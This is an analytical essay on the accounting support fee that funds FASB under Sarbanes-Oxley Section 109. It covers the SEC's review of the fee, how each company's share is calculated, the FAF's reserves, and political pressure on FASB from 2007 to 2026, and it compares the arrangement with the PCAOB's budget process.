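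The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) describes one of its reviews of the fee. The FAF's trustees approved FASB's 2025 budget on November 19, 2024, and sent it to the SEC three days later. The SEC examined the fee and the budgets of both FASB and the FAF. On January 17, 2025, it determined that the fee was consistent with Section 109 and ordered that FASB "may act in accordance with this determination". The SEC used almost the same words in its first such order, *FASB Accounting Support Fee* (2003).

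When the SEC issues an order telling FASB it may act, the order looks a lot like permission. CFO Dive (2026), a news site for finance executives, reported that the SEC had "approved" the 2026 fee. The SEC has also sometimes treated the budget as something FASB must ask for. In a footnote to its 2003 statement, it said it would review requests for budget increases if a staff shortage was slowing FASB down.

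The SEC still has less legal power over FASB's fee than over the PCAOB's budget. It has a detailed rule for the PCAOB's budget and can insist on a lower figure, as it did for 2026. To block FASB's fee, it would have to find the fee inconsistent with Section 109, which allows whatever is "necessary or appropriate" to pay for the budget the trustees have set. That phrase is broad enough that the SEC could probably argue that some of FASB's spending was neither, but it would have to make the argument in public and might have to defend it in court.

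The next clause limits the fee to FASB's recoverable expenses for the year, which can include operating costs, capital spending and accrued items. FASB therefore can't charge issuers extra to build a large reserve for future disputes. The limit also reassures issuers, because without it FASB could raise its income from the compulsory fee whenever it liked.

The law calls for one or more "designated collection agents" to collect the fee for FASB. The FAF chose the PCAOB and paid it about $209,000 for the work in 2018. The PCAOB now invoices each company, so FASB's trustees no longer have to persuade anyone to pay.

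Two clauses keep FASB's fees out of the congressional budget process. The fees "shall not be considered public monies of the United States", and nothing in the section subjects FASB to Congress's procedures for authorizing and appropriating public funds. Most federal agencies can spend only what Congress votes them, usually every year. A senator who dislikes an agency's proposed rule can try to amend the spending bill to bar the agency from spending money on it. FASB's funding isn't in that bill, so a senator who dislikes a FASB proposal would need to get a separate law passed or put pressure on the SEC.

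Sarbanes-Oxley did not fully protect FASB's fee from federal budget controls. The Budget Control Act of 2011 brought back sequestration, an automatic reduction in many kinds of federal spending that Congress had first created in 1985. The White House's Office of Management and Budget decided that it applied to FASB's fee, even though the fee is not public money under Section 109. According to the Financial Accounting Foundation's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis* for 2018, about $1.92 million of that year's fee, or nearly 7%, was unavailable. The budget office released the money for the next federal fiscal year, when a new amount became unavailable. Once this cycle was under way, the money was mostly delayed rather than lost, so the practical harm was small. But an office that answers to the president now had a say in when FASB could spend a private fee, and sequestration still applied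 in 2025.

The last clause of Section 109 lets FASB earn money from other sources, "such as earnings from publication sales", as long as the SEC judges that none of them jeopardizes its "actual and perceived independence". Because Congress included perception, a donation can fail this test even if, as defenders of donations usually argued, it did not affect FASB's decisions.

The section does not ban donations. In 2003 the FAF assured the SEC that neither it nor its boards would accept contributions from the accounting profession, and the SEC recorded the same assurance in 2025. The assurance does not mention gifts from other companies. The SEC would have to judge those under the general test. Because the SEC applies this test, FASB could not turn to new donors for help in a dispute with the SEC unless the SEC agreed.

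### How much each company pays

An issuer's fee depends on its market value, the price of its shares multiplied by their number:

*issuer's fee = total fee × (issuer's average monthly market value ÷ combined average monthly market value of all paying issuers)*

The averages cover the year before the fee. FASB's total fee for 2025 was $32.8 million, and CFO Dive reported that the 2026 fee was 11% lower, or about $29.2 million. If all the paying issuers were together worth $60 trillion, a company worth $3 trillion would owe 5% of the 2026 fee, or about $1.46 million, and a company worth $300 million would owe about $146. An investor with $1 million of shares in either company would bear about 49 cents of the fee.

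A company's share of the total fee depends only on its market value relative to other companies'. If every company's shares doubled in price, every bill would stay the same. A company's bill can rise in a year when its share price falls, if other companies' prices fall further.

Many issuers pay nothing. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company currently pays only if its average market value is above $75 million, and an investment company, such as a mutual fund, only if its value is above $500 million. The formula also counts just 10% of an investment company's value, so a $10 billion fund pays the same as a $1 billion manufacturer, or about $487 in the example above.

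FindLaw's *SEC Publishes Proposed PCAOB Rules For Funding* (2008) describes the PCAOB's original 2003 proposal, which had lower thresholds of $25 million and $250 million. Investment companies got the discount because they have a different structure and are simpler to audit. The PCAOB would also have dropped bills below $50 and rounded the rest to the nearest $100, so the $146 bill would have become $100.

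The proposal also exempted companies whose only publicly traded securities were bonds. Private companies and non-profit organizations that use FASB's standards don't pay the fee because they aren't issuers. Audit firms, once the largest donors, don't pay it either, although they may still buy FASB's publications.

The PCAOB has an unusually effective way of collecting thousands of small bills. Each invoice is due after 30 days and then bears interest at 6% a year. While a company's payment is overdue, its auditor may not sign an unqualified opinion, the ordinary clean report that investors expect. A company that needs the report for an urgent filing can get a short exception, and the PCAOB does not enforce the rule for debts of less than $50. Not paying also violates the law, and the PCAOB may report the violation to the SEC, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*.

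A company can dispute its bill within 60 days, but only by claiming that the PCAOB put it in the wrong class or miscalculated its share. It can't dispute the bill on the grounds that FASB spends too much or has proposed a bad standard.

### Why the fee covers only half of FASB's budget

FASB budgeted expenses of $55.3 million for 2026, including its share of the FAF's costs. The $29.2 million fee covers 53% of that, so about $26 million must come from other sources.

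Much of the difference comes from publishing. The FAF licenses FASB's standards to commercial publishers, which put them into their own research products, and it sells subscriptions and printed copies. In 2018 FASB's publications brought in $16.4 million, of which $14.2 million was license fees. The numbers of subscribers and licensed publishers were falling, but price increases more than made up for it. In 2006, in the early years of the fee, publications and subscriptions earned the FAF $17.1 million, while about 8,800 companies paid $22.4 million in FASB fees, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Professional Issues* (2007).

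The remainder comes from the FAF's reserve fund. The trustees aim to hold enough in reserve to cover the whole organization's budgeted expenses for a year, and they use any excess they expect at year-end to reduce the fees. The excess is mainly publishing profits, plus money the organization budgeted but did not spend. The FAF's reports show how much this reduced the fees in four years. The amounts taken from the reserve also reduced the fee for the FAF's other board, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), which writes rules for states and cities.

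| Year | FASB's fee | Taken from the reserve to reduce both boards' fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $24.0 million | $18.7 million |
| 2015 | $23.9 million | $19.0 million |
| 2017 | $27.8 million | $15.4 million |
| 2018 | $29.1 million | $11.1 million |

The fee is therefore a poor guide to what FASB spends. In 2018 it rose by $1.3 million, although the total expenses of the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF) fell by 5%. The FAF attributed the rise mainly to a smaller contribution from the reserve. The large contributions from the reserve in 2014 and 2015 were partly a one-time effect. The trustees had been holding an extra quarter's expenses on top of a year's worth, and began to phase out the extra in 2014, according to the FAF's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis* for 2015. A $2.5 million legal settlement over investment losses in 2007 also added to the 2014 contribution.

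Recent changes have been larger. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, an average of just under $5,000. The total fell to $32.8 million in 2025 and about $29.2 million in 2026, almost a third less in two years. CFO Dive, which reported the figures, did not explain the 2025 drop, the larger of the two.

Lower spending is unlikely to explain the $10.1 million fall in the fee. FASB's 2025 budget was just over $56 million, so it would have had to cut spending by 15% in one year, from about $66 million. A bigger contribution from the reserve in 2025 is more plausible. Or 2024 may have been the unusual year, with a small contribution from the reserve or a large capital project pushing the fee up. Higher interest rates may also have helped. In 2018 the reserve was in money market and short-term bond funds, which would have earned far more in 2024 than they did then.

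Political pressure is a less likely cause. The trustees had approved the 2025 budget by November 2024, and the SEC finished its review three days before President Trump returned to office. The fee fell by $3.6 million in 2026, under new leadership at the SEC, but the budget fell by only about $1 million, so publishing income or reserves must also account for most of that drop.

The 2026 budget did include some real savings. FASB cut three permanent technical staff and some paid leave, though it added two fellows and raised salaries by an average of 3%. The FAF's spokesperson called the budget appropriate for FASB's work. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that he expected no material effect on standard setting, partly because FASB had fewer large projects than in recent years. He saw the change as ordinary cost cutting, but thought the cuts at the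 PCAOB were meant to make the regulator "do less with less".

Francine McKenna, who teaches at Montclair State University, did not think the cuts would affect FASB's projects either. She expects the standards "they want to go fast like crypto" to go quickly, while others will never reach the agenda or will take as long as the revenue standard, which she put at 14 years. If she is right, a board's priorities can matter more than its budget, and the fee and the SEC's review of it do little to keep a board from choosing the wrong priorities.

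Unlike Section 109, the reserve would protect FASB if the SEC delayed or refused its order. Publishing income and GASB's fee would keep coming in, so the reserve would only have to replace FASB's fee. At the end of 2018 the Financial Accounting Foundation (FAF) had $61.1 million in reserve, enough to do that for about two years while it argued its case. One stated purpose of the reserve is to pay for operations during "any temporary or permanent funding transitions". The FAF could have protected itself for longer by keeping its surpluses, but it chose to give issuers a lower fee. This makes it harder to accuse FASB of hoarding money, but limits how long FASB could keep operating during a funding dispute.

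### The regulated companies still pay

The obvious objection to the fee is that FASB still gets much of its money from the companies that must follow its standards. In the worked example, the $3 trillion company pays 5% of the fee, which is 2.6% of FASB's budget. A large audit firm's gift in 2001 was about 3% of FASB's income, so the biggest payer today might matter almost as much as a big donor did then.

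Defenders of the fee can reply that each company's share is small and, much more persuasively, that no company can withhold it. The worry in 2001 was that donors with similar interests might withdraw together. Under Section 109 they can't, even if all 8,706 companies dislike a standard. The formula also fixes the amount, so a company can't offer to pay more in the hope of better access. Enron's chief accounting officer would have had nothing to bargain with if the payment requested from him had been compulsory and fixed in this way.

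The fee also arguably puts the cost on the right people. Investors gave FASB almost nothing when payment was voluntary. Now they all pay indirectly, through the companies they own and roughly in proportion to the value of their shares. But they don't gain a voice by paying. The company's managers receive the invoice, and they are the ones who write to FASB, the SEC and Congress.

Companies can still try to reduce the total, but they would save little money by doing so. Halving FASB's fee would save the $3 trillion company only about $730,000 a year, while a single accounting rule can change its reported profit by far more. A large company that campaigns for a smaller FASB budget is therefore probably trying to weaken the board. It would lobby the SEC, which reviews the fee and could end it by withdrawing its recognition of FASB, or Congress, which could repeal Section 109.

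## Pressure on FASB from the SEC and Congress since the fee began

The fee ended FASB's dependence on donors in 2003, but less than four years later the SEC delayed FASB's budget. Members of Congress have also put heavy pressure on FASB over stock options in 2003 and 2004, fair value accounting in 2009 and tax disclosures since 2023. FASB gave way on fair value, but it issued its stock option rule and has not withdrawn the tax standard.

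### A budget delayed for four and a half months

The SEC turned down a candidate to lead FASB even before the fee existed. Late in 2001 the FAF telephoned SEC chairman Harvey Pitt to tell him its choice. Pitt later recalled that he thought the candidate had some connection with the Enron audit, and that he rejected the choice and objected to the short notice. Four months later the FAF named Robert Herz instead. Pitt had no say over FASB's budget then, but FASB's standards had authority only because the SEC backed them.

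By 2006 the SEC also reviewed the budget. The FAF submitted FASB's 2007 budget at the end of October, earlier than usual, at the SEC's request, and the SEC sent back 40 to 50 questions. On December 11 the FAF told the SEC that it had chosen Herz for another term and six trustees for terms starting in the new year. That left 19 days, most of them in the holiday season. The SEC complained that such short notice was inconsistent with the spirit of its 2003 policy statement, which asked for "timely notice", according to Accounting Today's *SEC and Levitt ruffle FASB, GASB over appointments, structure*. The SEC does not seem to have objected to any of the candidates, and they all took up their posts.

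The SEC then sent the FAF a nine-page paper on its role in future appointments. On February 28, 2007, the SEC rejected a pay raise for FASB's members. On March 9 the FAF signed a two-page memo, shortened from the SEC's paper, and three business days later the SEC issued its order on the fee. The review had taken about four and a half months. The SEC had approved the PCAOB's budget in eight days, although the law gives it more power over that budget than over FASB's.

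Frank Minter, the FAF's vice president, said a member of the SEC's staff had told the foundation that the SEC wouldn't approve the budget until the foundation made the changes. Conrad Hewitt, the SEC's chief accountant, said the budget had "coincidentally" arrived while the SEC was evaluating candidates. The dates fit Minter's account better, though the long list of questions may explain part of the delay. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of FASB Accounting Support Fee for 2007* (2007) records that the SEC reviewed the fee and the budgets of the FAF and FASB, but it doesn't mention pay or appointments.

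Under the memo, the FAF must give the SEC at least 30 days, and preferably 45, to consider candidates for FASB and the board of trustees. Commissioners may propose their own candidates and interview the finalists, but the FAF makes the final choice. The FAF had wanted to exempt from this review members and trustees who had performed well and were due for a second term, but the SEC refused. A FASB member who votes for a standard the SEC dislikes therefore knows that the commissioners may interview him before his reappointment.

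Minter spoke with six FASB members and found "significant concern", more about the memo than about their pay. Herz said the SEC's relationship with FASB had changed under its new chairman, Christopher Cox, and that "control" issues bothered him. As a congressman in 2003, Cox had been one of 111 co-sponsors of a House bill to delay FASB's rule on stock options.

In 2007 the SEC obtained a permanent part in every appointment, apparently by withholding its decision on FASB's income. Pitt called the fuss "much ado about nothing", and Dennis Beresford, who had led FASB during the first stock option fight, said the agreement was not a big deal. They had a point, since Pitt's rejection of a nominee in 2001 went further than anything in the memo, but that rejection concerned only one person and Pitt gave a reason for it.

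### Whether review includes the power to refuse

Critics questioned the SEC's authority to do this. McIntyre (2007), in *A Camel’s Nose Under A Tent*, republished a post from an accounting blog that pointed out that Section 109 requires the SEC to approve the PCAOB's budget but not FASB's. *SEC Used Budget to Strong-Arm FASB* (2007), from a website for corporate lawyers, quoted a member who also argued that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act recognized the FAF's role in approving FASB's budget, and that Congress had meant to keep FASB as independent of the SEC as it already was. On this reading, the SEC could not refuse a raise that the trustees had approved.

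The SEC's spokesman, John Nester, replied that the Act requires the SEC to certify that the standard setter can do its job, which necessarily involves looking at its budget and governance. The Act's text partly supports him. It makes issuers pay their share of a "reasonable" fee, and the SEC can hardly judge whether a fee is reasonable without seeing what it pays for. A review would also have little purpose if the SEC had to accept whatever it found.

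These arguments justify questions about spending, and perhaps an objection to a raise, but not delaying the fee over appointments, which have no bearing on whether the amount is reasonable. The SEC could have pursued its aim more soundly by announcing that it was revising its 2003 statement to require more notice, and reconsidering FASB's recognition if the FAF refused. That would have been a public step backed by a drastic threat, and investors could have objected. Delaying the budget was less public, because the law sets no deadline for the review and the SEC could wait without issuing a refusal for the FAF to challenge. The FAF signed the memo instead of contesting the delay in court.

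The pay dispute ended quickly when the SEC accepted FASB's 2008 budget, which included an 8.5% raise for board members. Hewitt said FASB needed to pay more to attract and keep experts.

The SEC's defenders have a good general case. FASB's members are unelected private citizens, and their rules bind thousands of companies. Congress gave the SEC the power to make those rules, and the SEC has to answer to Congress for how FASB uses it. If the SEC could not question a budget or a candidate, it could only accept everything FASB did or withdraw recognition, and withdrawal would be so disruptive that the threat would rarely be believable. Independence from the SEC could also leave FASB more exposed to pressure from companies and audit firms. Arthur Levitt, the former SEC chairman, argued in The Wall Street Journal in early 2007 that FASB and its sister board, GASB, had "fallen captive to constituent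 groups". He wanted trustees chosen for their integrity and experience rather than for the interests they represented.

Having the SEC interview candidates might help achieve that. Damon Silvers, a lawyer for the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, was willing to accept SEC input into appointments if it was fairly open, but he objected to the SEC "holding the hand that holds the pen". The events of 2007 didn't meet his condition or fit the defenders' own argument. The SEC denied any connection between the budget and the memo, and Congress and investors can't hold an agency to account for pressure it says it never applied.

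### A smaller board with a stronger chairman

In December 2007 the FAF proposed changes to its own board and to FASB, and the trustees approved them in a closed meeting in February 2008. National associations would no longer select trustees directly, and more organizations could nominate them. The Accountant reported that the number of trustees would change from a fixed 16 to between 14 and 18, and that each would serve a single five-year term instead of three-year terms. These changes weakened the sponsors' control of the FAF, which Levitt had only partly loosened in 1996. The single term also gives trustees less reason to please whoever nominated them.

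The changes to FASB were more controversial. The board shrank from seven members to five in July 2008, and a simple majority could still pass a standard. The FAF envisioned a board with an auditor, a company accountant, an academic, a user of financial statements and one member chosen purely on merit (Hamilton, 2008, *FASB Will Be Reduced to Five Members and Chair Will Set Agenda*). The power to set the agenda moved from the majority to the chairman. The trustees said FASB needed to be more "nimble", but most of the comment letters opposed a smaller board. The CFA Institute Centre, which speaks for investment professionals, warned that fewer members would have more work and less time to hear from the people affected.

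A smaller board was also easier to influence. Passing or blocking a standard now required winning over three people instead of four. Persuading the chairman was enough to keep a subject off the agenda, and the SEC had just gained the right to interview candidates for that job. There's no evidence that the trustees intended this, and they may have wanted only faster decisions. They later reversed both changes to FASB. They first restored the board to seven members. Then in 2013 they gave control of the agenda back to a majority voting in public, which they and the chairmen thought would be more transparent, according to IAS Plus' *FAF approves change to FASB/GASB agenda-setting process and reappointment of Marc Siegel* (2013).

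### Fair value accounting in 2009

The five-member board soon came under pressure from banks during the financial crisis. Banks were losing money on mortgage-backed securities, investments that pay out what homeowners repay on their loans. FASB's rules required banks to record many of these securities at fair value, roughly the price they could get by selling them in an orderly market that day. The banks argued that panic had pushed prices far below what the securities would eventually pay. Recording the losses reduced the capital banks had to meet regulators' requirements, which could force them to sell securities and push prices down further.

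In late 2008 some financial industry groups asked the SEC to override guidance FASB had just issued and to suspend FASB's other work on fair value. Before the November G-20 summit, the Financial Accounting Foundation (2008) wrote to President George W. Bush, asking him to circulate a letter defending independent standard setting. The IASB had already relaxed one of its rules in October under European pressure, so American banks could complain that their rivals had an advantage. At the end of the year, in a study Congress had ordered, the SEC advised against suspending fair value accounting but recommended better guidance on applying it.

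On March 12, 2009, a House subcommittee questioned Herz. Its chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would act if the standard setters did not, and members pressed Herz to produce changes within three weeks. Two congressmen had already introduced a bill to move oversight of accounting standards from the SEC to a new board of financial regulators. FASB had begun work on the guidance in February and planned to finish by the end of June. It published proposals within a week of the hearing, took comments until April 1 and voted on April 2.

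One change, passed unanimously, gave companies more room for judgment in valuing securities when few people were trading. The other, passed by three votes to two, concerned debt securities that had lost value for a long time. Suppose a bank paid $100 million for mortgage-backed securities, now expected to receive $90 million in payments, and could sell them for only $60 million. Under the old rule, once the bank judged the loss more than temporary, it had to subtract the full $40 million from its profit. Under the new rule, if it did not intend to sell the securities and probably would not have to, it subtracted only the $10 million it expected never to receive. It still reported the other $30 million in its accounts, but outside profit.

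Investors in banks seem to have welcomed the changes. The accounting researchers Robert Bowen and Urooj Khan found that bank shares generally rose on news that made relaxing the rules more likely. Investors may have thought the old rules were harming banks, or they may have expected regulators to treat banks more leniently. Brad Badertscher, Jeffrey Burks and Peter Easton found that fair value losses had only a minimal effect on commercial banks' regulatory capital, and they found no general increase in the banks' sales of securities during the crisis. Their results weaken the argument that banks were being forced into ruinous sales and needed relief within weeks. The new impairment rule may still have been reasonable, since it distinguished between losses the bank expected to suffer and changes in market mood. The timing is harder to defend, because two weeks gave investors very little time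 to study and answer proposals that so many banks wanted.

The fee did not help FASB because nobody was threatening to take it away. Kanjorski threatened legislation, which Congress could have used to override the standard, move the power to recognize FASB, or repeal Section 109. FASB collects the fee only while it is the recognized standard setter, so its secure income could not protect it from a threat to its authority. Congress had forced FASB to retreat on stock options in the same way in 1994, when FASB still relied partly on donations.

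### The tax disclosure riders

In December 2023 FASB issued standard 2023-09, on income tax disclosures. Companies must show how much income tax they paid to the federal government, to the states and to foreign countries, and name every jurisdiction that received at least 5% of the total. Public companies had to start with their annual reports for 2025.

Investors had asked for this. FACT Coalition's *Harmful House Rider Punishes the Financial Accounting Standards Board* (2024), a letter from an alliance that campaigns for financial transparency, cites FASB's count of 83 meetings and other exchanges with 54 investors, who broadly supported the project. Business groups opposed it. The National Association of Manufacturers argued that it would cause "substantial competitive harm" by revealing sensitive information of no use to investors (Lugo, *Accountants’ New Warning*, 2025). In 2023 a group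 of House Republicans urged FASB to withdraw the proposal. They said that foreign governments would use the information to audit American companies, and that many foreign competitors would not have to publish as much because they followed international standards (Accounting Today, *House Republicans propose to withhold funds from FASB*).

Opponents then tried to act through the House's yearly spending bill for financial agencies. It is unclear whether they had already done so in 2023. *Financial Services and General Government*, a summary of that year's bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, lists a provision (known as a rider) against the SEC's climate disclosure rule and none about FASB, but it covers only some of the nearly 50 new riders.

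Section 556, a rider in the spending bill reported to the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), would have barred the SEC from using its funds "to review or approve the budget for the Financial Accounting Standards Board". The ban would have lasted "until the FASB withdraws" the "Accounting Standards Update on Income Tax Disclosures". The full Appropriations Committee took up the bill on June 13, 2024, and reported it four days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2025 Appropriations*. The rider went no further, and Congress did not enact it.

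The House committee tried again in July 2025 with the same wording. In the report accompanying the bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) claimed that the standard was "not aligned with the statutory requirements" of Sarbanes-Oxley, without specifying which ones, and that it harmed investors. It also complained that FASB had not independently and thoroughly analyzed the costs and benefits, and directed FASB, a private body, to withdraw the standard. The spending law that President Trump signed in November 2025 did not include the rider, and House and Senate negotiators removed it from their final compromise for fiscal 2026 (Flook and Leddy, 2026, *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts*). The House bill for fiscal 2027, released in April 2026, did not include it either.

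Section 109 was supposed to keep FASB out of this process. FASB's fees are not public money, and Congress does not vote on them. The riders restricted the SEC's money instead. The SEC is also funded by fees, which stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulator pay, but it can spend only what Congress allows each year. If its staff could not work on FASB's budget, the SEC could not issue its yearly order, and in practice FASB has not been able to bill companies without one. Congress could therefore have cut off a private fee without acting on the fee directly. The Tax Policy Center's *Congress Moves To Allow Large Corporations To Continue To Hide Tax Payments* called this use of Congress's power over the SEC a "cudgel".

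Under the rider, FASB could still have argued that the fee is "subject to review", that nothing in the Act requires an order, and that the PCAOB should send out the bills anyway. Companies would probably have disputed those bills, and no court has decided whether they would have had to pay. The FAF could also have drawn on its reserve for a while. The rider therefore seriously threatened FASB's funding, but would have taken time to affect it. It also looks self-defeating, because it would have suspended the SEC's review, which is the main check on FASB's spending.

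FASB did not withdraw the standard. CFO Dive reported that when FASB's chairman, Richard Jones, was asked in November 2025 whether it might do so under serious pressure, he said he could not speculate, but added that the standard was out and "it's effective". FASB's spokesperson said it had received no recent formal request from lawmakers to withdraw it. Jack Castonguay, the Hofstra accounting professor, called the threat "unprecedented". FASB has faced threats to override it before, so what is new is the use of its funding to try to force it to withdraw a particular standard.

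The fee had little to do with the outcome. Zorka Milin, the FACT Coalition's policy director, thought the Senate had no interest in the rider, and by late 2025 companies were already gathering the information. The 2009 threats came during a crisis, with a deadline and support from both parties. The tax riders came mostly from House Republicans, who never won the Senate's support, and FASB was able to wait.

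### The SEC's priorities and FASB's next members

The SEC, like the House committee, has raised costs and benefits with FASB. In December 2025 Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, listed oversight of FASB as one of his office's five priorities. He encouraged FASB to keep strengthening its cost-benefit analyses, so that standards balance the benefits to investors against the costs to companies and auditors. He also asked it to consult everyone affected well before it finalizes a standard.

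There are good reasons for this advice. A rule that costs companies a great deal and tells investors little is a bad one, and FASB can defend its standards better if it has compared their costs and benefits. But companies can estimate the cost of new software and staff fairly precisely, while nobody can put a reliable figure on what investors gain from a clearer view of tax risk. If FASB has to show that measured benefits exceed measured costs, companies will have an advantage in every dispute. Hohl did not call for that requirement, and his advice doesn't show that he agreed with the House committee about the tax standard.

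He also praised FASB's "responsiveness", including "its agenda decisions related to crypto assets". The SEC's interest in the agenda is not new, since it reserved the right to refer problems to FASB in its 2003 statement. Still, praise for particular choices lets FASB's members infer which projects will please the agency that reviews their fee and interviews candidates for their jobs. Companies' growing use of crypto assets may well need new rules. The test of FASB's independence would be whether it moves as fast on a subject that investors want addressed and the SEC does not, and no such case has come up under the present SEC leadership.

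The SEC may now be less able to examine FASB closely. Hohl acknowledged that his office's staffing had "declined significantly", though it was hiring again. A smaller staff will probably ask fewer detailed questions about FASB's work, but the commissioners keep their formal powers.

Hillary Salo, FASB's vice chair, will become its chair in July 2027 and serve until June 2034. She has been FASB's technical director, an audit partner at the Big Four firm KPMG and an accounting fellow at the SEC, which regulates FASB (Ervine, 2026, *Financial Accounting Foundation Names Next Chair of FASB*). The FAF still has to fill the seat she leaves, for a five-year term (Deloitte, 2026, *Hillary Salo Appointed as Chair of FASB*).

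In November 2026 the FAF appointed Brent Woodford, who oversees accounting and tax at The Walt Disney Company, to a five-year term that also starts in July 2027. He replaces Marsha Hunt, another member from industry, so his appointment does not give industry more seats on the board. Dalia Blass, who chairs the FAF's trustees, praised his "firsthand perspective as a preparer" (Umesh, 2026, *FAF appoints Disney executive Brent Woodford to FASB*). Woodford has also worked in equity research, which may help him read accounts as an investor does. If the tax standard comes back to FASB, he will know from experience what it costs a multinational to comply.

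The SEC had the right to propose other candidates for both posts and to interview the finalists. The public announcements don't show whether it did either. Investors could more easily judge the SEC's influence if the FAF published this after each appointment.

### Did the fee make FASB more independent?

No study appears to have separated the fee's effect on FASB's decisions from that of everything else that changed after 2002. Neither Ramanna's finding about members' backgrounds nor Zeff's collection of lobbying disputes does so.

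In the 1990s, when FASB took donations, it backed down from requiring companies to record stock options as an expense. It imposed the requirement in 2004, after the fee began, although House members again tried to stop it. But by then Enron and WorldCom had discredited companies' case against the rule, the IASB had adopted a similar one, and many American companies had started to record the expense voluntarily. Any of these could explain the change as well as the fee does.

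A researcher could compare proposals with final standards and count how often FASB moved toward what the big audit firms had asked for in their comment letters. If donations had bought influence, the firms' success rate should have fallen after 2002 relative to that of groups that had given little, such as investors. But the firms may have lost influence for other reasons, because Arthur Andersen collapsed and the surviving firms got a new regulator in the same two years that the fee was introduced. The study would also miss proposals that FASB dropped before publishing them, and a cautious board would be most likely to give way at that stage.

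## The audit regulator and the government accounting board, two other bodies paid by compulsory fees

Two other American bodies are funded by compulsory fees much like FASB's, and comparing the three helps show which details of a fee matter. The PCAOB, the audit regulator, gets its money under the same section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as FASB, but the SEC has far more control over it. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), FASB's counterpart for states and cities, gets its money from securities dealers, who don't have to follow its rules, and the SEC has no say over its budget.

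### Job protection and the Supreme Court

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members and must approve its auditing standards and budget. But under the U.S. Code, the SEC may remove a member only after offering a hearing and finding that the member willfully broke the law or the board's rules, willfully abused the position, or failed without a reasonable excuse to enforce the rules.

The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*. The PCAOB had inspected a small Nevada audit firm, Beckstead and Watts, and criticized its work. The firm and the Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group it belonged to, sued, arguing that the board was unconstitutional. The Court agreed in part, by five votes to four. The Act let SEC commissioners dismiss PCAOB members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss the commissioners only for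 good cause. A president who thought the board was doing its job badly could therefore neither remove its members nor make the SEC remove them. The Court left the rest of the Act in force, and the SEC can now dismiss board members at will.

The PCAOB is set up as a private non-profit corporation, but the Court treated it as part of the government. The ruling doesn't obviously apply to FASB, because the FAF appoints FASB's members. But it suggests that a board whose members a federal agency appoints can't rely on a law to protect them from dismissal. If the Court's June 2026 decision on presidential firings extends to the SEC, the SEC's commissioners have also lost their protection, and a president could change the PCAOB's membership by replacing the commissioners who appoint the board.

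### Replacing the board, and an attempt to abolish it

Administrations have used this power. In June 2021 the SEC, under a new Democratic chairman, dismissed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited candidates for all five seats. In July 2025 Erica Williams, who had led the board since 2022, told her staff she was leaving at the request of Paul Atkins, the SEC's new Republican chairman, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair's Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms*. The article noted that the SEC could also replace other members or cut the board's budget, and within about seven months the SEC had done both.

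Early in 2026 the SEC filled four of the PCAOB's five seats, naming Demetrios Logothetis, a retired auditor from the Big Four firm EY, as chairman and Mark Calabria, Kyle Hauptman and Steven Laughton as members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* lists Kara Stein, a former SEC commissioner, among those who lost their seats, and describes such a change after an election as "nothing new". PCAOB members serve staggered terms, which normally keep one administration from choosing the whole board at once, but not when the SEC can end any term early.

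In 2025 House Republicans tried to go further, with a provision in President Trump's main budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the provision broke the rules limiting what such a bill may contain, and the final law did not include it. The transfer would have let legislators restrict inspections through a rider, as some of them tried to do with the SEC's review of FASB's budget.

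### How the SEC approves a budget

The SEC gets involved in the PCAOB's budget much earlier than in FASB's, as the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows. In March 2025 the PCAOB described its plans for 2026, and the SEC responded with guidance. The PCAOB then sent a preliminary budget, and the two staffs met several times to discuss it. A government shutdown delayed the SEC's response, which it calls a "passback" letter, until November 26. The PCAOB's members voted on the budget only after that, on December 19, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026.

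The board members knew what the SEC wanted before they voted, so the SEC hardly needed to refuse openly. The SEC's order mentions the passback letter but not the cuts the SEC requested in it, so investors can't tell which savings were the board's idea.

Two articles by the journalist Soyoung Ho, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (2025) and *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026), give the main figures.

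| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | about $375 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | about $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | about $317,000 | −42% |
| Staff at year-end | 864 | 817 (expected) | −5% |

Companies pay $280.3 million of the 2026 fee, and brokers and dealers pay $25.7 million. The fee fell twice as fast as the budget, so the PCAOB must be getting more of its money from other sources. It expected to spend about $24 million less than budgeted in 2025, and that unspent money probably accounts for much of the difference.

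The pay cuts drew the most attention but save only about $1.3 million a year, or 3% of the budget reduction. Their larger effect is on who will want the job. A senior partner at a large audit firm can earn several times the new salary, as can many of the lawyers who might otherwise apply. The people still willing to serve may be retired, wealthy or planning to return to the industry.

### Stewardship or a weaker regulator

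Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, argued that the PCAOB must manage its support fee carefully because the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers". Companies can't contest the PCAOB's spending themselves, so someone else has to. He called the SEC's oversight a crucial check on a board with considerable authority over audit firms. In 2007, as a commissioner, he voted against the PCAOB's budget over a 3.3% raise for its members. He made the same argument then about their salaries: "If we do not oversee those, nobody else can."

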